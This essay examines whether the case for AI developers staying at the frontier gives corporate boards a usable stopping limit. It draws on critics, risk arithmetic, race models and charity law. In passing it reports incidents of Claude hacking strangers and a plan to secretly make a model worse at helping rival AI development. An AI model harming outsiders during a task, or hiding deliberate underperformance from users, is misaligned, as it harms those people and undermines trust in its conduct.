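# Whether the Case for Staying at the AI Frontier Gives Boards a Limit They Could Apply

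## The argument for staying at the frontier and the boards that rely on it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies can build them. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have a legal purpose beyond profit, which is to develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Both also sell their models and raise money on a very large scale. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company warned investors in the listing's prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

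Anyone who accepts this warning needs a reason to build and sell the technology. The usual reason is that a safety-minded developer lowers the overall risk by being among the makers of the most capable models, and so should earn the money this requires. This is the *frontier-presence argument*. Directors rely on it when they approve a training budget, a product launch or a share sale for that reason, even if the minutes don't record it. A judge or an attorney general may later have to decide whether the law allowed them to do so.

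### The claims in the chain

A compact official version appears in the document that describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. There Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call the company's position a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. They add that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and buys influence over policy and industry norms. Taken apart, the argument has five claims:

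1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this developer builds it.
2. This developer is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. A place at the frontier lets it study safety on the strongest models, change how rivals and lawmakers behave, and occupy ground that a careless developer would otherwise hold.
4. Staying there takes commercial revenue.
5. The good it does this way is greater than the harm it does by speeding AI up.

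The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If revenue were unnecessary, for example, a developer might still have reason to stay at the frontier but would lose this reason for selling so much.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can act through every channel open to a person working at a computer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave earlier grounds for expecting such a system. The computation that went into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and more computation had made models better in a predictable way. But that forecast drew on a period when Anthropic's founders were themselves contributing to progress. By the company's own account, several of them worked out the "scaling laws" behind the forecast,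 and their team led the training of GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model. A board needs a *counterfactual*, which is harder to get: what would have happened if the developer had acted otherwise, for example by slowing down or leaving the field. The counterfactual has to cover timing, because if AI arrives two years later without this developer, there are two more years for work on safeguards. The claim that powerful AI is "coming anyway" doesn't distinguish that delay from no change at all.

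A company's claim to be more careful than whoever would replace it at the frontier depends on who that replacement would be, and the expected replacement has changed. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, chiefly because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, according to Nolan. By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was describing a different replacement. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of the benefits or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Being more careful than an authoritarian government is probably an easier test to pass than being more careful than a competitor, so directors who rely on the comparison ought to know which one they are making.

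The oldest argument for staying at the frontier is that it makes safety research possible. In 2023 Anthropic gave several reasons why this research needs large models. The worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and if large models are dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. The company also argued that renting access to another developer's model was not enough, because only the developer that built a model can study its internals or retrain it. A separate benefit is *norm-shaping*, which means getting rivals or lawmakers to adopt safer practices through example, competition or advocacy. A third is *displacement*, which means taking the lead, the customers or the staff that a less careful developer would otherwise have had. A board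 could have good evidence for one of these benefits and none for the others. For example, if every rival adopts a published safety technique, that is evidence of norm-shaping, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from a less careful developer.

Amodei calls his version of norm-shaping the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to draw the rest of the industry into them. He rejects another reading people often give the phrase, that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins his company because of some responsible practice, for example, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other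 companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a first-hand account of a plausible mechanism, but Amodei has a large stake in its being true, and a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

The need for revenue is the claim that has grown most. Training frontier models is expensive, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's registration statement, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It also reports that Anthropic held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing. The company is rich, but it has promised to spend several times what it has. Whether it needs the revenue depends on whether it needed to commit the $800 billion, which in turn depends on how close to the frontier it has to be.

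Last comes the *acceleration cost*: the added risk when a developer's own work, or rivals' response to it, makes AI advance faster than safeguards. If S, N and D stand for the risk removed through safety research, norm-shaping and displacement, and A for the acceleration cost, the argument needs

S + N + D > A.

Amodei acknowledges that A is not zero. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He judges that Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall, though he grants that the company has made many mistakes. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This matters to directors because it implies that a developer could drop back somewhat, keep part of N and perhaps shrink A.

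Amodei states the aim as reducing the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Directors vote instead on particular decisions, such as whether to train the next model, release it this quarter, or sign another contract for computing power. The company could reduce risk over its whole life and still increase it with its next release.

### From 2023 to November 2026

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic based its case for staying at the frontier on research access and said little about money. It described acceleration as a difficult trade-off, because safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. To limit acceleration, the company said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It also said that after training the first version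 of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research first and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

The same statement also provided for stopping. Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, based on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In a pessimistic scenario, it said, safety is essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced systems, and the company's job is to gather evidence of this and warn others. In a nearly pessimistic one, the company might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic added that it should always act as though it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. A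 published policy of that kind, linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, is now called a *safety framework*. A *competitor clause* is a term in such a policy that changes the developer's obligations according to what rivals do.

By 2026 the argument for staying at the frontier included commercial success. In September Amodei described Anthropic's "middle way" as showing that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially. He also wrote that the industry must slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic committed unilaterally to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, but left limits on pace to coordination among companies and governments.

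The November essay keeps the 2023 theory but changes the conditions for stopping. Amodei calls halting or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023 the company was to assume that it might be in the bad case until evidence showed otherwise. In the new essay, work continues until a belief changes, and Amodei does not specify in that passage what evidence would change it or whose belief counts. A parenthesis in a chief executive's essay doesn't need the precision of a board resolution, but a director who wanted to apply the 2026 sentence would have less to go on than with the 2023 one.

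### What a limiting principle is

A *limiting principle* is a rule, stated in advance, that separates the conduct an argument justifies from the conduct it does not. The law of self-defence is an example. It lets a person under attack hit back, which would otherwise be a crime, but only within limits that people can learn before any fight starts. The threat must be imminent, and the force must be no more than the danger reasonably calls for. When the attacker turns and runs, the permission ends, and a defender who chases and strikes the attacker again commits an assault. The details vary from place to place, but some such limits exist nearly everywhere. Without them, people could use force whenever they thought it made them safer, and because people who use force usually think so, the law would allow almost any violence.

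Critics of the argument for staying at the frontier say it sets no limit and could excuse any acceleration. Whether or not they are right, the problem matters little for a commentator. Someone who writes that the world is better off with Anthropic in it can look at the evidence again next year and retract the claim without harming anyone.

Directors act under a *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the people or purpose they serve. They make commitments, such as contracts for computing power, that still bind the company after they stop believing the reasons for them. They learn most of what they know about risk from executives who hold stock. They also have to give reasons that an outsider can check, and a reason that would have supported every possible decision is weak support for the one they made. Courts usually decline to second-guess directors who were informed,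 free of conflict and acting in good faith (the *business judgment rule*), but in some settings they apply *enhanced scrutiny*, which requires directors to show reasonable grounds and a proportionate response.

Timing also matters. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come if and when the public benefit becomes costly. By then the people deciding will have strong reasons to conclude that they have not yet reached the limit. This is why a board would benefit from a *stopping criterion*, a condition fixed in advance that obliges it to slow, hold back or end an activity. A limiting principle has to take this form before directors can apply it.

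### The two kinds of board

Neither structure has much precedent. According to Fortune (2026), which reported on a Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors inside a for-profit structure: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Anthropic is a Delaware *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, gives that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The 2021 wording, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the company's certificate of incorporation, referred instead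 to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither version mentions the frontier, rivals or revenue, so the frontier-presence argument is the directors' theory of how to serve the purpose, not part of the purpose itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board, while the founders hold just over half the votes on most other matters. Experts told Ortutay that these arrangements give the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

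OpenAI is a charity that controls a PBC. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* gives both the same mission and says the structure ensures that this mission and commercial success "advance together". That account is more optimistic than Amodei's and describes no tension between the two. The Foundation was to own only about a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but it can halt new AI systems that it finds dangerous. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Attorney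 General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Directors of a charity owe a *duty of obedience*, which requires them to keep to its stated purpose and is not weakened by stockholders' interests. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that, under the agreements with the two states, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The two boards had nearly the same members when the restructuring went through. The only difference, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who heads the safety committee and belongs only to the charity's board.

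## Whether the argument can ever tell a board to stop

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic is and listed nine of its actions from the past year that worried him. Amodei answered at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. The exchange is useful to a director because Calvin raised specific decisions with Amodei, the person who most often argues for staying at the frontier.

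Four of Calvin's items concern speed. Anthropic had an in-house team designing chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and was spending massively on computation to speed up AI research. Claude now "led" 26% of AI development tasks. Two more items concern the company's safety framework. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk, and it had written a weaker companion policy with no binding terms on how it uses models internally.

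The other three are political. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. It had said, after a set of White House AI accords, that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems.

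Amodei disputed the thrust of the list but conceded parts of it. He wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from Anthropic's "basic theory of change", the race to the top, which he said he had repeatedly learned works far better for a company at the frontier. On that view the chips, the computing deals and the automated research are ordinary business, and he added that they came before his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the changes to the safety framework as flexibility the company needs. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark about second place and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them, though Mowshowitz reads him as thinking that the right number of such errors is not zero. He gave his own list of safety choices that had cost Anthropic money, which he believes far outweighs Calvin's, and said he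 was proud of the record as a whole. He also thanked Calvin, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day.

Every mistake Amodei admitted here concerns something Anthropic told politicians or the public. On every item about how fast to build, he answered that a company at the frontier does this sort of thing. That answer sets no limit on size, so it would justify a computing deal for $50 billion or $5 trillion as well as one for $500 billion. This is why critics think the argument can be used to justify every case.

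Anthropic does sometimes hold back. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh is more or less a critic of Anthropic, having led a research infrastructure team there and resigned in about August 2026, partly from doubt that the world was better off with the company in it.

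But a limiting principle has to let a board work out its decision in advance. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public as too dangerous. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. Thompson accepts in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the cautious roll-out made sense. However, a director who knew only the frontier-presence argument could not have predicted either decision, because the argument supports both. Withholding a model sets an example to rivals, and releasing it earns the revenue that keeps the company at the frontier.

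Amodei's remark about dates might be the start of a limit. If it helps his defence of the computing deals that they came before his call for a slowdown, that defence should be weaker for a deal signed afterwards. But he made the remark in reply to Calvin, and a board that wanted to use it as a rule would have to know how much weaker the defence becomes.

### What other critics add, and a sympathetic insider

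Zarkesh's letter explains how the argument could expand without anyone deciding that it should. People who think their company is likelier than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as worth pushing forward. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. That bar still left room for such a decision, but each of the company's positions followed from the same premise about rivals, so its conclusion could change a great deal without any change in the premise.

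Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks the trouble is that Anthropic sincerely believes it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough. He argues that this belief "excuses decision after decision", and calls it a most beautiful coincidence that the resulting policies are also great for business. For a director, this is more worrying than an accusation of bad faith, because being honest doesn't protect against it.

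Thompson's most telling example comes from the launch of Fable. Anthropic said it would secretly make the model worse at helping anyone develop frontier language models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it feared accelerating other developers who might not have matching safeguards. It soon walked the policy back, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. The episode proves that Anthropic counts acceleration as a harm when rivals use Claude to achieve it, but not, as Thompson infers, that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be making frontier models at all. Calvin's list includes Anthropic using Claude to speed up its own research. Anthropic's objection to rivals doing the same is consistent with this only if Anthropic is much more careful than they are.

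The critics can also fit every case to their charge. When Anthropic decided to keep all user data for 30 days, saying this was necessary to prevent misuse, Thompson counted the decision as commercial interest justified as safety. Anthropic later reversed it, and Zarkesh counts the reversal as safety giving way to competition. If both adopting a policy and dropping it count against the company, the critics should also state a rule in advance.

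*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, has the broadest support of these criticisms and the least detail. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026). They include the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The signatories disagree with one another about AI, and one of them, Guillaume Verdon, became known online for campaigning to speed it up. They accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing "to build it first", and of seeking power in the name of the greater good. The Center for AI Safety, which published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also signed, and described the problem as a disconnect between branding and conduct. But the frontier-presence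 argument is that a worried developer should build, so warning about AI while building it is not in itself inconsistent. The signatories would have to show that the building does more harm than good, or that no evidence could ever change Anthropic's mind, and their three-sentence statement doesn't attempt either.

Nate Soares, another signatory, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is not confident about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "*change the circumstances*" that seem to make it necessary. This is a limiting principle of sorts, similar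 to the rule in some places that people may not use deadly force in self-defence if they could have safely retreated. A board could apply it by asking what the company has done this year to make its own presence less necessary. Because nobody ever does everything in their power, a board would find it hard to apply the principle strictly.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Claude's constitution, took a more sympathetic view when he joined Anthropic. He thought the company did more good than harm in expectation. His reasons were that frontier developers can do some valuable things that others can't, such as showing the public alarming behaviour in the strongest models, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He also gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's future, and thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.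 He thought the only viable justification for trying was that somebody else might do it anyway, and warned that people can very easily give bad justifications of this form. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. Someone can therefore accept the argument for staying at the frontier and still believe it has a limit, though Carlsmith didn't say where that limit lies.

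### The mirror test

One way to look for a limit, called the mirror test here, is to remove the company's name from the reasons in a board paper and ask whether a rival's directors could adopt them in good conscience.

New entrants can easily use the argument. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about who would otherwise build powerful AI first, mainly Google. Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and Elon Musk had similar worries when he started xAI in 2023. Each new company added a competitor, and its founders could justify this by saying that powerful AI was coming, that the likely leader was not careful enough, and that the world needed a better one.

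A careless rival can make most of this argument too. Its directors can sincerely believe that AI is coming anyway, that staying at the frontier takes revenue, and that they would be better stewards than an authoritarian government. They can even believe that they are the careful ones, since few people think of themselves as reckless. They would find it harder to name safety practices that other companies copied from them, or profitable things they declined to do. This suggests that norm-shaping distinguishes a careful company from a careless one better than displacement does, because a claim to have improved others' conduct can be checked against that conduct, while a claim to be the better winner can rest on self-regard alone.

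Under a stricter, moral version of the test, each company should follow the policy it would want every company to follow. If all of them did, nobody would race. Carlsmith considered this version and rejected it for Anthropic's case, arguing that some participants intend to race whatever anyone else does, and that one company's restraint has no influence on them. That seems right as far as it goes. It also means that failing the mirror test doesn't make a company's argument false. If five developers each claim to be the most careful, one of them may be correct, but the failure shows that nobody can tell which one from the stated reasons. A director can use the test to strike out every reason that a careless rival could also give and see what is left.

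### How much acceleration the argument allows

A board can also approach the question with arithmetic. The condition S + N + D > A becomes something closer to a budget once it has probabilities in it. A simple version needs five quantities:

- *d* is the chance of catastrophe if a careless developer leads.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer leads.
- *p* is the chance that the careful developer does lead.
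- *n* is the amount by which better norms cut the risk when a rival leads.
- *a* is the acceleration cost, expressed as added risk.

If the careful developer stays out, a careless one leads and the risk is d. If it takes part, it leads with probability p, and the risk is then c. Otherwise a rival leads, but this is a rival whose conduct has improved somewhat, so the risk is d − n. The acceleration cost comes on top either way. The total risk with the careful developer present is therefore

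pc + (1 − p)(d − n) + a.

The board can justify presence only if this is less than d. Subtracting the first two terms from both sides gives

a < p(d − c) + (1 − p)n.

The right-hand side is the most risk from acceleration that the developer's presence can offset. Its first term is displacement and its second is norm-shaping. Safety research has no separate variable because it lowers c when the developer uses it and raises n when rivals do.

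Suppose, purely for illustration, that a careless leader means a 30% chance of catastrophe and a careful one 15%. The careful developer has a 30% chance of leading, and its example cuts rivals' risk by two percentage points. Displacement then reduces risk by 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 points, and norm-shaping reduces it by 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4 points. The allowance is therefore 5.9 points of added risk. If each month of acceleration adds half a point, because it leaves less time to prepare safeguards, the developer may speed the field up by about 12 months in total. At 13 months the added risk would be 6.5 points, and by the same argument that justified its presence, the developer should leave.

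So the charge that the argument could excuse *any* acceleration is mistaken in principle. On these figures it excuses a year.

The model is crude because it treats catastrophe as a single event and assumes that acceleration adds the same risk whoever leads. It also leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner, which Amodei takes seriously. Counting them would enlarge the allowance. A board could refine the model on each of these points without removing the limit.

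### Being in the race and taking the next step

Most of the items on Calvin's list were steps that a company already at the frontier took to stay there or get further ahead, and each step needs its own allowance.

Suppose the developer in the example is a close second and could move into first place. Its chance of leading would rise from 30% to 35%, and its example would carry more weight, so n would rise from two points to three. The allowance would then be 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.03, or 7.2 points. That is an increase of 1.3 points, enough to offset less than three months of acceleration. If taking the lead speeds up the whole field by four months, it uses two points of the allowance, and the board should vote against it.

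But presence as a whole still passes. The table follows the same developer through four positions, with d fixed at 30% and c at 15%. The months are cumulative.

| Position | Chance of leading (p) | Cut in rivals' risk (n) | Months the field has sped up | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the field | none | none | 0 | 30.0% |
| Well behind the leaders | 15% | 1.5 points | 1 | 27.0% |
| Close second | 30% | 2 points | 6 | 27.1% |
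| First | 35% | 3 points | 10 | 27.8% |

A board will approve the move to first place if it compares the resulting 27.8% risk with the 30% risk had the company never existed, but will refuse if it compares it with the 27.1% risk of staying second. Repeatedly using the first comparison, which is the wrong one, is dangerous because an argument with a real limit can then work in practice like one that justifies every move. The developer in second place has reduced risk by 2.9 points, and each further step like this one adds back 0.7. The board could approve four such steps in a row and bring the risk to 29.9%, recording truthfully each time that the world was still safer than it would have been without the company.

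It is also the best reply to Amodei's answer to Calvin. He may be right that Anthropic's theory of change requires it to be at the frontier, and that being there requires a great deal of computing power, but it doesn't follow that every chip team, computing contract and automated research programme passes. These items probably differ a good deal, since some computing power goes to serving customers, while spending on automated AI research is meant to make AI advance faster.

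Amodei could reasonably answer that the steps may not be separable. Developers have to reserve enormous amounts of computing power years ahead. If turning down one contract means dropping out of the frontier within two years, the choice really is between staying at the frontier and leaving it, and the larger allowance applies. But directors shouldn't assume this. They should ask management what the company would look like with half the contract, and compare the proposal with the best available alternative, which will seldom be closing down.

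The table also shows why it matters whether the remark that "you can't do safety from second place" is literally true. If it were, every benefit would depend on being first, and a board could use that to justify almost any acceleration. Amodei's own footnote about companies that aren't in the lead suggests that it isn't literally true. In the example, even the developer well behind the leaders does about as well as the close second, because it has sped up the field by only one month.

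*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. It predicts that this lead will be less than a month, but acknowledges that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If that is right, n is above zero, but being first gives the company very little time. Hurrying everybody by four months to gain one month for itself would be a poor trade, even if the company used that month perfectly.

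### What makes the allowance shrink

The allowance falls towards zero as c approaches d and n approaches zero. If the careful developer's own risk is 28% instead of 15%, and its example cuts rivals' risk by only half a point, a 30% chance of leading gives an allowance of 0.95 points, which covers less than two months. A developer can get into this position without becoming less careful, because its rivals may improve. Zarkesh reports that the more Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns about AI, the harder it became to dismiss the thought that the work was doing harm. If Anthropic caused that improvement, it may count it under n. But the improvement also lowers d, which reduces the benefit of displacing rivals. A board that leaves d where it was five years ago while also claiming to have reformed the industry counts the same benefit twice.

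Carlsmith noted a related mistake, which is to imagine the world without Anthropic but forget that its staff would be doing something else. Some would presumably work on safety at rival companies. If that lowered the rivals' risk from 30% to 27%, three of the 5.9 points would disappear, because the right comparison is with the rivals as they would be without Anthropic.

The allowance also shrinks if rivals would slow down too. So far the arithmetic has assumed that everyone else carries on at the old pace when the careful developer holds back. If its restraint would instead lead the others to slow by six months, the risk without its push is 27%, and the allowance falls from 5.9 points to 2.9, or less than six months of acceleration. An even chance of a 12-month slowdown has the same effect. If the others were certain to slow by a year, there would be no allowance left.

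There is some evidence that rivals might follow if Anthropic slowed down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the industry. A favourable response commits them to nothing, so a director shouldn't give it much weight. OpenAI has since given up something valuable by publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which tends to improve as training does. Zarkesh says that frontier laboratories guard few things more closely, and that OpenAI released the figures with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may believe a slowdown based on this measure would suit its own competitive position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Neither event shows that rivals would follow if Anthropic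 slowed down alone, but both make it harder for a board to assume there is no chance of it without first asking them.

Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China have held back national and international cooperation. If so, the way a developer argues for its own place at the frontier might make a general slowdown less likely, and the inequality does not include that harm.

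A board also has to be consistent about how dangerous AI is. According to Soares, Amodei told the interviewer Anderson Cooper that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That doesn't by itself defeat the frontier-presence argument, because if every risk in the example were a tenth as large, including the risk that each month of acceleration adds, the allowance would still be about 12 months. But a board may not take an alarming view of AI when it estimates the risk of a rival winning and a relaxed view when it estimates the risk of going faster.

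### Formal models of a race

The inequality treats c as fixed, which assumes that a careful developer stays equally careful whatever its rivals do. Economists and philosophers have built models in which competition determines how careful a developer can be and still win. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as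 a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where every team can see every other team's capability. Let the leader be ahead of the runner-up by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − g, and can then expect a payoff of about s − g. If it accepts second place, it expects s(1 − e). It will hold off as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − g, which works out as

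s ≤ g/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the runner-up from overtaking. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − g/e when the gap (g) is smaller than the enmity (e), and zero when it is larger. With enmity at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives an 80% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.4 gives 20%.

This mostly weakens the frontier-presence argument, because an extra competitor tends to narrow the gap at the top. If capabilities fall at random across a range, the expected distance between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. A well-meaning entrant just behind the leader makes the leader cut corners, and one just ahead has to cut corners itself. Leading helps only if the lead is wide, which makes CA23's estimate of a lead of less than a month more troubling. A board that puts its own risk at 15% should ask whether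 it assumed a comfortable lead when it chose that figure.

Enmity matters as much as the gap. With a gap of 0.1, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, even though no team gets better at safety. Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's distrust of its competitors is about enmity in this sense. Less intuitively, teams in the same paper's model take greater risks the more they know about one another's capabilities. This result doesn't necessarily count against disclosures like OpenAI's, because the main reason to disclose is to make an agreement to slow down together possible, and the teams in the model can't make one.

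The model is unfair to careful developers in one important way, because all its teams care equally about safety and differ only in capability. It leaves out c, d and norm-shaping. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, separates developers who take precautions from those who skip them, and follows what happens as developers copy whichever approach is more successful. The outcome depends heavily on how long the race lasts. When a decisive advantage is within reach in the short term, developers who ignore safety win. This links c and p, which the inequality treats as independent, because in a short race the precautions that keep a developer's c low also lower its p. If staying careful cut the developer's chance of leading from 30% to 20% in the earlier example, the allowance would fall from 5.9 points to 4.6. The company could avoid that loss by becoming less careful,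 but then it would lose the difference between c and d on which the allowance depends.

A director can't use these models to determine what Anthropic or OpenAI should do, because the models contain no data from real laboratories. But they do give a director reason to doubt that a careful company stays as careful in a close race.

### Who supplies the numbers

The frontier-presence argument can give a board a reason to stop, but only after the board and its managers have supplied five numbers. Small differences in those numbers can change the result. The first-place developer in the table had sped the field up by ten months, which counted five points against it. Its presence passes the test only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 21%, so it passes at 15% and fails at 22%. No known method can distinguish a 15% risk from a 22% risk for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

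Outsiders can partly check some of the inputs, such as the pace of development. An outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But the board also needs to know how much faster the whole field moves as a result, and how much danger each month adds. The remaining inputs are judgements about the company's own virtue, prospects and influence, and about its rivals' lack of virtue.

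The people making those judgements have reasons to make them in their own company's favour. Zarkesh describes an institutional incentive to stay pessimistic about competitors, because the more charitably Anthropic views them, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. This creates pressure to keep d high in the inequality. Zarkesh felt the same pressure personally, and didn't appreciate the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. This is one person's account, but it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest or greedy.

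Combining the mirror test with the arithmetic shows how the limit can fail. If three developers are in fact equally risky and have no good influence on one another, the correct allowance for each is zero. But if each believes it is the careful one and uses the figures from the example, each allows itself up to 5.9 points of acceleration, and together they could add nearly 18 points to the risk of catastrophe. All three boards would have done the calculation correctly and stayed within the limit it gave them, and no director reading only one company's papers could find the mistake.

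## Which duty the board owes and how closely a court would look

A judge reviewing one of these decisions would probably not redo the board's calculations. Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware judges mostly ask how directors reached a decision and whose interests they were serving. They also distinguish what directors ought to do (the standard of conduct) from how closely a court will examine a decision when someone challenges it (the standard of review). A director can therefore owe a demanding duty that a court is very unlikely to enforce.

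Lenient review helps directors who rely on a prediction about rivals, because nobody can prove what a less careful company would have done with a lead it never had. Directors will usually win if the judge asks only whether they honestly believed the prediction and had some information behind it, but if they have to show good grounds for it, they will struggle to defend figures such as a rival's chance of causing a catastrophe.

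### A charity's duty to its purpose

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation run a charity, so they owe the duty of obedience as well as care and loyalty. The best-known American case on that duty involved Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a long-standing specialty hospital in New York. In 1999 its trustees wanted to close it, sell the property and spend the money on outpatient clinics. In effect they argued that the old way of serving patients no longer worked and that a sale would pay for a better one. New York law required a charity to get a court's approval before selling nearly everything it owned. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, and the hospital's own doctors opposed the sale.

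The New York Supreme Court refused to let the hospital's trustees sell its assets in *In the Matter of Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital* (1999). The trustees had to show that the price was fair and that the sale would promote the hospital's purposes, and they showed neither, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*. A board may sell its assets to pay for a new mission only as a carefully chosen last resort, not because the land has become valuable. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported that the hospital then had to weigh offers from about half a dozen interested buyers and choose the one that best reflected its mission.

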